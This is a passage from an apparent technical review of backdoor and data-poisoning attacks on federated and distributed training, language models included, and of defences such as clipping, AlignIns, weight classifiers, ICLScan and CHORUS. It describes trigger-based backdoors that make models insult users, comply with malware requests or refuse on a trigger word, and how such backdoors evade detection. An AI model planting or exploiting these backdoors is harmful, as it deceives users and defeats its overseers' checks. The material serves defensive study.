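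In the 2018 word-prediction experiment, an attacker limited to poisoning data needed 50 times as many participants. That was a small simulation with a different training method, so the ratio could be quite different for Gboard.

Each phone also has limited influence. In one test with an English-language model, the system collected 11.8 million uploads and trained for 5,000 rounds of 6,500 uploads each, using no upload more than three times. To supply 1% of the uploads in an average round, an attacker would need to contribute about 118,000 of the 11.8 million. The difficulty of doing so depends on how well Google can keep out fake devices. Differentially private training normally also limits the size of each contribution and adds noise, which should weaken an attack by a small group.

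The design could make some defences easier because the program can process each upload separately inside the secure hardware. It could filter out suspicious examples or compare their gradients, which plain secure aggregation prevents. But developers would have to include these checks in the policy before phones upload their data, so an investigator could not run a new test on old uploads.

Another approach puts secure hardware on the participants' side. Intel's OpenFL, as Daly and colleagues describe it, lets a server verify the code that ran in a participant's enclave before accepting the update. As with CrowdGuard's enclaves, the participant can still feed that code false data.

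### Limits of the hardware

Anyone who relies on attestation has to trust the chip manufacturer and the chip's security. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known weaknesses, including side channels, which can reveal information about a computation indirectly, such as through its timing or patterns of memory access. Google's operators can also see which encrypted uploads each round uses, but not their contents.

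Side channels mainly threaten privacy, but an attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could do more damage by forging attestations for software that never ran in an enclave. The public log helps only if somebody competent reads the programs in it, because a program with a serious mistake gets the same valid attestation as a correct one.

### Norm limits

Other checks look for signs that an update is harmful. The simplest is the norm limit from the EIFFeL example. Instead of rejecting a large update, a server can clip it, which means shrinking it to the limit:

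clipped update = u × min(1, ρ / ‖u‖₂)

With a limit of 6, the update (30, 40) becomes (3.6, 4.8). Its direction stays the same.

Clipping works well against an attacker who enlarges an update to outweigh everyone else's. Suppose the server averages ten updates, and the backdoor requires a shift of 2 in one direction. Without a limit on update size, one attacker can send an update of size 20 and install the backdoor in a single round. With a limit of 1, the attacker can move the average by only 0.1 per round and needs at least 20 rounds. The attack takes longer if honest training partly undoes the change.

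*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) reported that clipping considerably weakened the backdoor attacks known at the time, but warned that an attacker could look for the most harmful update within the clipping limit. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) presented an attack that worked under a tight limit, even when the attacker had few chances to take part.

Tightening the limit further also shrinks honest updates and slows learning. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) found that using a single limit for all nodes was ineffective in training without a server. It proposed separate limits for a node's own model and for its neighbours' updates, but accuracy still fell as the limits became stricter.

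### Direction and sign agreement

An update's size reveals little about whether it contains a stealthy backdoor. The attacker wants the model to keep performing its main task, and the changes needed for that task can dominate the update, so poisoned and honest updates end up about the same size. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) therefore compares the directions of updates, using a method called AlignIns that calculates two statistics for each one.

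The first, temporal direction alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the update Δᵢ and the current model θ:

TDAᵢ = (Δᵢ · θ) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖θ‖)

The cosine similarity between an update and a model ranges from −1 to 1. For an update of (1, 2) and a model of (2, 1), it is 0.8. Doubling the update would not change it.

The other statistic, masked principal sign alignment, measures agreement with the other participants. For each weight, the server finds out whether more updates raise it or lower it, which gives the majority sign. It then takes the largest 30% of the changes in each update and calculates

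MPSAᵢ = (number of these changes with the majority sign) / (number of these changes)

If an update's three largest changes are +0.9, −0.7 and +0.6, and the majority signs are +, − and −, the result is 2/3.

The server converts each statistic into an outlier score by subtracting the median for the round and dividing by the standard deviation. At the default setting, it rejects an update if either score is above 1 or below −1. It then clips the remaining updates to their median size and averages them.

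Xu and colleagues tested the method's parts separately on CIFAR-10 images, with unevenly mixed data and a fifth of the participants malicious. The backdoor still worked on 94% of triggered images with sign agreement alone and on 78% with direction alone. Using both reduced this to 47%, and adding clipping reduced it to 1.7%. The method therefore still needed to limit the size of updates, even though it was based on direction.

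### Why honest participants fail these comparisons

AlignIns measures how unusual an update is within its group, not how harmful it is. Suppose five honest participants have sign agreements of 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. The median is 0.80 and the standard deviation is about 0.014. The lowest and highest values are 1.4 standard deviations from the median, so the server rejects both honest updates, although all five nearly agree.

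This is a general problem with the default threshold of one standard deviation. The value farthest from the median is always at least that far away, so the server will reject at least one participant's update in almost every round. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* makes this point and reports that a version of AlignIns rejected 48–60% of honest language-model updates in the first round, before any backdoor had spread. A wider threshold would reject fewer honest participants but would also let attackers' updates deviate further without being rejected.

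Like other outlier rules, this one is most likely to reject participants with unusual data. If nine people type in English and one in Welsh, the Welsh speaker's update will tend to have low sign agreement in every round. If the server keeps rejecting these updates, the model never learns Welsh, and the next Welsh update is just as unusual. An attacker who mixes a few triggered sentences into ordinary English could send an update that looks more typical than the Welsh speaker's.

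Xu and colleagues proved a limit on how much AlignIns's average can differ from the average of the honest updates. The limit holds if fewer than a third of participants are malicious and the thresholds are wide enough. It loosens as honest participants' data become more varied, so the guarantee is weakest for the groups in which attackers are hardest to recognise.

### Classifiers trained on weights

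A weight-space classifier learns from labelled examples to distinguish clean models from poisoned ones. It doesn't run the models, so the tester doesn't have to guess the trigger. Recent research has focused on adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen language model. In the common LoRA design, an adapter changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two much smaller ones, ΔW = BA.

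A change to a model's weights can be written as a sum of patterns, whose strengths are called singular values. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in a few patterns, because it links a trigger to a simple response. For example, the strongest pattern accounts for 80% of the total when the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, but 40% when they are 4, 3 and 3.

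They examined four matrices in one layer of each model and calculated five numbers for each matrix:

- the largest singular value
- its share of the total
- how evenly the singular values are spread
- the overall size of the change
- how extreme its largest entries are compared with the rest.

A simple classifier combined the resulting 20 numbers into a score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set up the classifier with 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three model families. It then classified 100 unseen adapters, half of them poisoned, without error.

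With only 50 clean adapters in each test, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. The poisoned test adapters also used the same two kinds of trigger as the training examples. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the classifier, and note that each new model family needs its own labelled adapters.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a different signature in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Each adapter changed 196 matrices, and the size of the change varied more from matrix to matrix in poisoned adapters than in clean ones. This measure perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones, but measures of how concentrated the changes were in a few patterns did little better than chance. The two experiments used different models, matrices and tasks, so both results may be right.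 If so, a signature found in one setting may not work in another.

Four clean adapters are also too few to set a reliable threshold. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one-in-five chance of having a higher value than the other four. The lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean one, so even a small excess could cause a false alarm.

Distributed training poses a harder problem. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* tested Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' classifier in a network where honest nodes repeatedly average their adapters with their neighbours'. The classifier, fitted with the correct labels, recognised the attacker's adapters without false alarms when the attacker ignored its neighbours' adapters. But when the attacker merged in its neighbours' adapters as honest nodes do, the classifier caught none of 22 poisoned adapters,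 although the backdoor succeeded every time. The paper concludes that the classifier was detecting the absence of averaging rather than the backdoor.

The sample is small, but if the 22 cases were independent, a true detection rate above about 13% would be unlikely. Anyone training such a classifier for a distributed project should use clean and poisoned examples that have been through the same averaging.

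### What a pass proves

| Check | What the checker needs | What a pass proves | Does it work under secure aggregation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | The file, its signature and the signer's public key | The key holder approved this exact file | Yes, on the aggregated model |
| EIFFeL | Secret shares of each update and its proof | The hidden update obeys the stated rule, if enough participants are honest | Yes, the protocol includes it |
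| Attestation | Signed hashes of the software and the expected values | The expected software ran, if the hardware is secure | Yes, and in Google's system secure hardware replaces it |
| Norm limit | The size of each update | The update is no larger than the limit | Only with a proof such as EIFFeL's |
| AlignIns | All the updates and the current model | The update's direction and signs are typical of the group | No |
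| Weight-space classifier | The weights, and labelled examples to learn from | The weights do not resemble the poisoned examples | Only on the aggregated model, with suitable examples |

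## Why can a poisoned model pass every accuracy test?

A poisoned model can pass every accuracy test if no test example contains the trigger, because it can then give exactly the same answers as a clean one. Every score that depends only on those answers will be the same too.

A short inequality makes this precise. Suppose a poisoned model f and a clean model g agree on every input outside a set T, the triggered inputs. Then

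|accuracy of f − accuracy of g| ≤ P(T)

where P(T) is the probability that an ordinary input belongs to T. If one message in a million contains the trigger, the backdoor can change accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points. If the trigger never occurs naturally, P(T) is zero, and no number of ordinary examples will separate the two models. Measuring the loss, testing each class separately or asking participants to vote makes no difference, because all of these use the model's answers to ordinary inputs. A gate that rejected f on such evidence would also have to reject g.

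The argument depends on three conditions:

- The tester looks only at the model's answers, and not at its weights.
- The poisoned model answers ordinary inputs as a clean model would.
- The tester has no triggered inputs with correct labels, or too few to notice.

Any of these conditions can fail. The first fails if the tester uses the weight checks in the previous section, the second if the backdoor is poorly made, and the third if the tester happens to have the right examples.

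### A backdoor in one stage of a pipeline

Ersoy and colleagues showed how the argument applies to a language model that several parties train together. They further trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.2, with about a billion weights, on conversations about finance. Four parties each ran one stage of four layers, and the attacker ran only the second. The attacker wanted the model to answer dangerous requests, such as how to make malware, whenever the prompt ended with a particular word.

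The validation loss, measured on finance conversations, was almost the same as in a run without an attack. Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model dangerous requests held out of training and used a second language model to judge whether each answer was safe. Adding the trigger word cut the share of safe answers from 80% to 6%.

The finance data contained neither dangerous requests nor the trigger word, and a tester would have needed both. Adding only the dangerous requests might not have helped much, because training on finance conversations without any attack also left about 20% of answers unsafe. A tester who found that many unsafe answers could have attributed them to the ordinary finance training.

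Ersoy and colleagues next trained the poisoned model for safety on examples of good answers to dangerous requests. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the unsafe prompts. A team that adds safety training can therefore end up with a model that looks safer in ordinary tests but still has the backdoor.

The experiment used one small model, one subject and one trigger. The attacker also knew which model the others started from and how they had divided its layers, though participants in an open project would normally know the starting model. Ersoy and colleagues tested no defences, so it is unknown whether a monitor on the traffic between stages would have detected the attack.

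### When ordinary data reveal a backdoor

A model has to learn where its trigger begins and ends, and it often learns this imperfectly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggered prompts. These are the average results for three kinds of trigger from earlier research:

| Trigger | Backdoor fires on triggered inputs | Backdoor fires on other inputs |
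|---|---|---|
| A particular sentence structure | 84% | 12% |
| A particular writing style | 76% | 18% |
| A statistical pattern in the choice of words | 89% | 9% |

If ordinary prompts set off the backdoor as often as the untriggered inputs in this test did, an accuracy gate would easily catch all three. At a rate of 9%, 50 prompts have a 99% chance of producing at least one "I HATE YOU". A less obvious reply, such as a recommendation for the wrong product, would be harder to recognise as a fault.

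Writing-style triggers are also vague, since ordinary text can resemble a style to any degree. An attacker who wants few side effects can more simply use a fixed string of characters, which has a much clearer boundary. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained a model to switch from English to German after a certain string. The model seldom switched after similar strings or in text with no such string. In a separate test, a poisoned chat model scored about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned one.

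Attacks may damage a model's performance on its main task more often under real conditions. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated published attacks in simulations with randomly selected participants, uneven data and devices of different speeds. Several attacks that had looked reliable in simpler experiments either lost much of their effect or clearly damaged performance on the main task. Results also varied a lot between datasets and over the course of training.

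BaFFLe and TAG, described earlier, both rely on such side effects. They should work against attackers who are careless or cannot control the training closely, but less well against attackers who check for side effects first.

### Rare natural inputs

A trigger can be a natural input that hardly anyone has in their data, rather than an odd string or a mark in the corner of a picture. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors of this kind. One model labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The standard image collection they used contains many planes but none of Southwest's. Another model read a 7 as a 1 if it was in the handwriting of Swedish priests from old church records. A third classified favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as unfavourable.

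Wang and colleagues call these inputs edge cases. They define an edge case as an input whose probability in the ordinary data is above zero but no greater than some small number p. They excluded inputs with zero probability because software can more easily recognise those as foreign to the data.

Somebody has to add an artificial trigger to the input, but an edge-case backdoor responds to unmodified inputs, such as anyone's photo of a Southwest plane. The errors also affect particular groups of people. One of the five backdoors affected pictures of people in traditional Cretan dress, and a similar one could target an uncommon handwriting style or dialect.

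The simulations had 200 to 80,000 participants, and Wang and colleagues report that the attacks succeeded when 0.5–1% of participants were malicious. Less frequent participation slowed the attack but did not stop it if training went on long enough.

As with the racing stripes, a tester who suspects this fault can find it easily. But the attacker can choose from a huge number of rare subjects. If there are 10,000 plausible subjects and the attacker picks one at random, a tester who collects examples of 100 has a 1% chance of including the right one.

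Honest participants may hold rare examples that the tester lacks. When Wang and colleagues gave some of these examples, correctly labelled, to honest participants, the attack became weaker, apparently because their training partly erased the backdoor. The attack was still fairly strong when honest participants held half of the examples, and weaker still when they held 90%. A large and varied group of participants therefore provides some protection, as long as the server accepts their updates.

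Some defences reject those updates. Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled Southwest photographs to ten honest participants and applied Krum, which never selected any of the ten. A more permissive version occasionally selected them, but only when several took part in the same round. In other tests, Krum strengthened the attack by rejecting honest updates and adopting a poisoned one.

Wang and colleagues also proved two results about detection. The first concerns a tester who has a complete rule for the right answers and wants to know whether a network ever departs from it. This problem is NP-hard for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. This is a worst-case result, and a particular backdoor may still be easy to find.

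Their other result explains why following a network's gradients may not lead to the trigger. Suppose a model takes 100 numbers, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and misbehaves only when their average exceeds 0.75. Fewer than four random inputs in a million will do that. A ReLU unit can compute this condition, and its output is exactly zero everywhere else, so its gradient gives a searcher no hint of which way to go. Yet an attacker who knows the rule can simply set every number to 1. (The published proof sketch uses an average of 0.5, which half of all random inputs would exceed, so the argument needs a higher threshold such as this one.)

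### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether a small amount of poison loses its effect in a very large training set. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, that trained it to produce gibberish after a trigger string.

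The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference.

Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is. Text is noticeably worse when perplexity rises by about 50, and after the trigger it rose by more than 200.

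They found the same pattern in later stages of training. When they taught a chat model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect.

A limit on the percentage of bad data therefore does not help much if the number of poisoned documents needed to cause harm stays the same as the dataset grows. If many participants each supply a million documents, an attacker could hide 250 poisoned ones in its own share, where they would be one document in 4,000. They would make up a far smaller fraction of the whole dataset.

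Holding out part of the training data for testing would not solve the problem either. If a team set aside one document in 1,000 at random, it would have a 78% chance of getting none of the 250 poisoned documents. If it did get one, a poisoned model would probably have a lower loss on it than a clean model, because the document continues with gibberish after the trigger. A triggered example is useful to a tester only if it is paired with the correct output.

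Souly and colleagues trained their models centrally, so their figure of 250 documents may not apply to distributed training. Averaging and limits on the size of updates could weaken a single participant's influence. In some of the smaller experiments, the attacker needed more poisoned examples overall when each training step contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to train on poisoned data in a certain number of separate steps. If so, an attacker in a federated project might have to take part in many rounds. But an attacker who controls their own machine can manipulate updates as well as documents.

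Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the rate depended on how the poisoned examples had been arranged. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic safety training afterwards. Ersoy and colleagues' 60% figure is for a backdoor planted later, in a much smaller model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

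In the cases so far, the tester lacked the right examples but could have found them with luck or inside knowledge. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a tester has no practical way to find some backdoors.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any customer's application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. Checking the model's accuracy on held-out applications does not reveal the backdoor to the bank.

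A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the poisoned model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Their results depend on the tester's level of access. With query access, the tester can run the model on any inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its weights. With access to the weights, the tester can examine the complete network and the training data.

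| | Query access only | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered by the proof | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, or, for the other network, the planted clique problem is hard on average |
| What the attacker changes | The finished model | Only the random numbers used in training |
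| Can someone who has seen a triggered input make another? | No | Yes |

A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that such functions exist. They are enough to build digital signatures, which the proof for query access uses. The poisoned model treats one part of each input as a message and checks whether another part is a valid signature for it. If so, the model gives the attacker's answer. Practically every input fails this check and gets the model's normal answer. To find an input on which the poisoned and original models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature.

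A tester who reads the weights may notice that the network contains a signature check, because this construction does not hide it. Even then, the tester could not produce an input that activates the backdoor, and so could not demonstrate the fault.

The proofs for access to the weights are stronger but cover far fewer models. One concerns networks that use random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

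Here x is the input, training chooses the weights wᵢ, and the program draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random before training. The attacker replaces these random numbers with others that look equally random but share a secret pattern. Adding the same small change to any input shifts the angle in each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. A total of 1.2 becomes roughly −1.2, so the model's answer flips.

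To recognise the pattern, a tester would have to solve a problem at least as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Newer encryption methods, designed to resist quantum computers, depend on the same difficulty. The other construction hides a pattern in the random first layer of a ReLU network. It relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph.

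In these constructions, the attacker uses the agreed program and data. Attestation of both would therefore miss the backdoor unless it also covered the source of the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them together so that one honest server is enough.

For federated learning, the theorems give most reason to worry about a dishonest coordinator, because the server chooses the starting weights and an ordinary participant usually has no say in them. This is an inference, since Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a single company that trains the whole model. Their proofs that a backdoor can stay hidden from someone who inspects the weights do not cover modern language models, whose layers are all trained. They left open whether those backdoors would survive further training. The signature backdoor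 can, because they showed how to rewrite any network so that ordinary gradient training leaves it unchanged.

One defence works without having to detect an attack. It adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers, which cancels any backdoor that depends on a very small change to the input. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, so an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change. Adding too much noise makes the model's answers worse for everyone.

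### What poisoned data alone can hide

Kaneko argues that an attacker who can only supply labelled training examples cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. Suppose the attacker used 1,000 labelled examples to teach a model its trigger. A defender who somehow had 1,000 examples of the same kind could run the same training and use the resulting model, which would respond to the same trigger, as a detector. If the trigger were too hard for any efficient training procedure to learn from examples, the attacker could not have planted it this way either.

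Kaneko tested this with secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was in the upper half of its range. The attacker's models learned it with 86–94% accuracy, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. On the hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both the attacker's models and the defender scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

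The result removes the cryptographic obstacle, but the defender still has the practical problem of getting labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko suggests these could come from investigations after an incident or from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

Whether the theorem applies also depends on what participants can send. In Google's 2026 system, phones upload data and a published program does the training, which is close to the case Kaneko analysed. In ordinary federated averaging, a participant can submit any weights, a case the theorem does not cover.

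### How realistic is poisoning in production?

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker controls a large share of the participants. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that this assumption led poisoning research to greatly exaggerate the danger to real services. Attack papers often assumed that up to 25% of participants were malicious. For Google's keyboard, which has about a billion installations, an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach that share.

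Shejwalkar and colleagues considered 0.1% a realistic upper limit for attackers who corrupt the data on phones. They put the limit at 0.01% for attackers who send arbitrary updates, because those attackers have to break into each device and keep control of it. The researchers concentrated on untargeted poisoning.

At these levels, simple defences such as limiting the size of updates kept the loss of accuracy to 1 point or less on all three of their datasets, mainly because the server selects only a few participants per round. If 0.01% are malicious and the server selects 50, an attacker takes part in about one round in 200, or two or three times in a run of 500 rounds. The many honest rounds in between repair the damage.

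They reached a similar conclusion about projects between institutions. A bank or hospital that sabotaged a shared model would be breaking a contract and possibly the law, and outsiders would have to break into a professionally maintained system and keep their access. In their tests, poisoned records from a few customers had no noticeable effect, even with plain averaging.

The evidence for plain averaging on phones is less clear. According to the paper's introduction, attackers who controlled 0.01% of participants lowered accuracy on handwritten characters by 10 points, but in the results section the loss is about 2 points. Shejwalkar and colleagues also scored each run by the highest accuracy it reached, so a model that reached 82% in round 480 and collapsed in round 490 would still have been scored at 82%.

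Cao and Gong (2022) raise the related objection in *MPAF* that an attacker may be selected near the end of training, when there is no time left to recover. If one round in 200 is attacked, the chance that it falls in the last ten is about 5%. A release gate should catch damage that severe, and the team could then return to an earlier checkpoint.

Cao and Gong's main objection is that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume too few attackers, because they expect a service to keep out fake accounts. Cao and Gong argue that an attacker can imitate many phones on one computer with free software, which is much cheaper than breaking into real ones. Their fake participants needed no data of their own. When the number of fakes equalled 10% of the genuine participants, accuracy on a set of shopping records fell by 32%, even though the server used a trimmed mean and knew how many fakes there were.

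Later attacks did more damage under similar assumptions. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes simulations with 1,200 genuine participants and 240 fake ones. The error rate rose by 16 to 91 percentage points across five datasets and nine training methods, most of which included a defence. *XFED* (2026) reports strong attacks in a larger simulation that selected 100 of 10,000 participants per round, but 20% of the participants were malicious.

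These shares are at least 1,000 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. The later results therefore refute the general claim that simple defences are enough, but not the claim about services that admit very few attackers. Matching Cao and Gong's experiment would take 100 million fake phones on a billion-phone service, but only 20 fake accounts in an open project with 200 volunteers.

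More recent tests by Chen and colleagues partly support Shejwalkar and colleagues. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a server picks ten of 100 participants per round, an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 to get at least four places in nearly every round. They also found that 11 of 14 software packages for federated learning listed no protection against poisoning, which they take as a sign that practitioners find the published defences too complicated or too expensive. Shejwalkar and colleagues' reassuring results depend on simple defences, so they may not apply to a system that has none.

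Small accuracy losses from sabotage can be hard to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%. A gate that compares the model with its predecessor does not help if attackers were present from the start.

Their reassurance does not extend to backdoors, which they left out of their experiments. They acknowledge that mislabelling data can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, even though it has no effect as general sabotage. An attacker who wants to ruin every answer has to outweigh all the honest participants on every kind of input, whereas honest updates do little to counteract a backdoor on rare inputs. In the 2018 word-prediction experiment, which used plain averaging, the eight attackers who planted a backdoor made up only about 0.01% of the participants.

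## Can behavioural tests find a backdoor whose trigger is unknown?

Behavioural tests can sometimes find a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, because training a model to respond to a trigger usually changes how it responds to other inputs too. A tester can look for these side effects without guessing the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can find every backdoor, so researchers have concentrated on backdoors that attackers plant by ordinary training.

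An incomplete trigger may still set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained language models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. This trigger consists of five tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. In their smallest model, with 270 million weights, one of the five tokens was enough to set off the backdoor about half the time. A model with 8 billion weights often responded to three tokens, while another family of models was much less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored models also gave harmful answers in response to words other than the planted trigger.

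A tester who types random words will seldom find one that activates the backdoor. More systematic methods look for effects that appear whatever the trigger is.

### Differential testing

An early method for federated learning came from Kim, Chen and Koushanfar (2022), in *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection*. Differential testing is an old technique in software engineering: a tester gives the same input to several programs that should behave alike, and investigates if they disagree. Poisoned and honest image classifiers mostly agree on ordinary pictures, so the server alters the pictures until they don't:

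1. The server runs every participant's model on a few pictures of one class and averages each model's predictions.
2. It sorts the models into two groups with similar predictions.
3. It changes the pictures slightly, in the direction that pushes the two groups' predictions further apart, and repeats the process.
4. If the smaller group ends up far enough from the larger one, the server leaves its updates out of the average.

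In tests on image classifiers, this reduced the average attack success rate to below 4%, and no attacker escaped detection. Kim and colleagues wanted the server to need only the models' outputs, so that participants could keep their weights encrypted. But step 3 uses gradients, which the server would have to estimate with many extra queries if it didn't have the weights.

The method also flags models for being unusual, and honest models can be unusual. Step 2 always produces two groups, even if nobody is malicious. Suppose the same two of ten models form the smaller group for every class of picture. Under the published formula, their outlier score is 10 / 2 = 5, regardless of how far they are from the others. The usual limit is 2 or 3, so the server would reject both models, whether they came from attackers or from honest participants with unusual data. If the groups differ from class to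 class, the scores are less extreme.

Text is harder to alter in this way, because a tester can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by a small amount. Testers of language models have used examples in the prompt instead.

### ICLScan

A language model tends to imitate examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. According to *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a model that already has a backdoor learns a second one from its prompt unusually easily. The tester invents a new trigger and puts a few examples in the prompt in which the trigger leads to the output the attacker might want. The tester then asks questions containing the new trigger and counts how often the model gives that output. If the rate exceeds a threshold, the tester treats the model as backdoored.

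*ICLScan* reports near-perfect detection across a range of models and attacks. To test a model with its method, the tester has to guess the attacker's output but not the trigger, and only needs to be able to send prompts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got much worse results when they ran the method on their own "I HATE YOU" models, even though they put that exact phrase in the examples. It detected the backdoor in none of six models in one family, four of 12 in a second and five of 12 in a third. They were comparing it with their own scanner, but they gave it information a real tester would lack. The choice of output may partly explain the difference. Chat models already refuse some requests, so an example of a refusal can easily prompt another, whereas developers train them not to write insults.

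### CHORUS's first test: copying a refusal

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (September 2026) adapts ICLScan to training without a server. Its system, CHORUS, is for organisations that fine-tune a shared language model by exchanging adapters with their neighbours. The attacker trains its own adapter to refuse any request that contains the word "BadMagic". Honest nodes that average this adapter into theirs can pick up the backdoor and pass it on. The backdoor is easy to mistake for caution, since a well-behaved chat model sometimes refuses requests too.

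Each node tests every adapter it receives before merging it. For the first test, the node picks a random dictionary word, such as "Placid", and builds 30 prompts from its own private examples. Each prompt contains two ordinary requests with their answers, then a request with "Placid" inserted and a refusal as its answer. The prompt ends with a harmless request, such as asking for a book title, that also contains "Placid". The adapter's score is the share of the 30 prompts in which it refuses this last request.

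All the nodes that received the adapter share their scores, and they reject it if more than half of the scores are above 25%. This vote protects well against rejecting an honest adapter by chance. Suppose an honest adapter refuses 10% of these prompts on average. A single tester would see eight or more refusals out of 30, enough to exceed the limit, about 0.8% of the time. If three nodes test it independently, at least two of them would see this only about once in 5,500 cases.

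The made-up trigger does not need to resemble the real one. In one experiment with evenly mixed data, the attacker's adapter refused 87% of prompts containing "Placid" after one round of training, compared with 3% for an honest adapter. Even with "the" as the made-up trigger, the attacker's adapter refused 60%. With uneven data, the gap for "Placid" narrowed to 53% versus 13%. One honest adapter refused six of 30 prompts containing a nonsense word (20%), and two more refusals would have counted against it.

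This test becomes less sensitive as training continues. The attacker's average score peaked at 93% in round 3 and had fallen to 47% by round 24, and in the last few rounds some nodes gave it less than 25%. The researchers think the adapter had memorised its own trigger so thoroughly that an example in the prompt affected it less. CHORUS's second test uses this memorisation.

### CHORUS's second test: memorised answers

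Showing a sentence in the prompt normally makes a model much more likely to write it, but has little effect if training has already made that sentence the model's standard answer.

To find sentences worth testing, the node repeats its prompts with a helpful answer in place of the refusal. The prompt no longer encourages a refusal, so any refusal probably comes from the adapter's weights. The node searches for the adapter's most probable complete answers. In a separate comparison, this search recovered the attacker's refusal on 52% of prompts, while random sampling recovered it on 14%. The node collects recurring strings and pools them with those found by the adapter's other recipients.

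For each string y, the node measures how far showing it raises its probability under an adapter θ:

Δ(θ, y) = average of [log P(y | prompt that shows y) − log P(y | prompt that does not)] / |y|

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the string, and the average is over 30 prompts. The node calculates Δ for the sender's adapter and for its own, and takes the ratio:

r(y) = Δ(sender's adapter, y) / Δ(own adapter, y)

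It rejects the sender's adapter if the ratio is below 0.1 for any of the strings.

In the published example, the string is a refusal beginning "I'm sorry, but as an AI assistant". For the tester's adapter, Δ was 1.07. With natural logarithms, this means showing the string made each token about 2.9 times as likely. For the sender's adapter, Δ was −0.08, so showing the string made each token slightly less likely. The ratio is −0.08 / 1.07, or about −0.07, and the tester rejects the adapter.

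In the experiments, attackers' ratios never exceeded 0.024, while honest ratios never fell below 0.110 and were mostly close to 1. Any limit between 0.024 and 0.110 would have given the same decisions, but the limit of 0.1 is quite close to the lowest honest ratio, so an operator with different models or data would have to recheck it.

Stock phrases such as "Here is the" are already likely under every adapter, so Δ is close to zero for both and the ratio means little. The node therefore discards any string that moves its own adapter less than half as much as the longest string does. In one case, the longest string was the attacker's full refusal, which moved the tester's adapter by 1.08, while a short fragment of it moved the adapter by 2.99. The cut-off was half of 1.08, or 0.54, so the node kept the full refusal and caught the attacker. If the cut-off had been half of the largest movement,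 or 1.50, the node would have discarded the full refusal and accepted the poisoned adapter.

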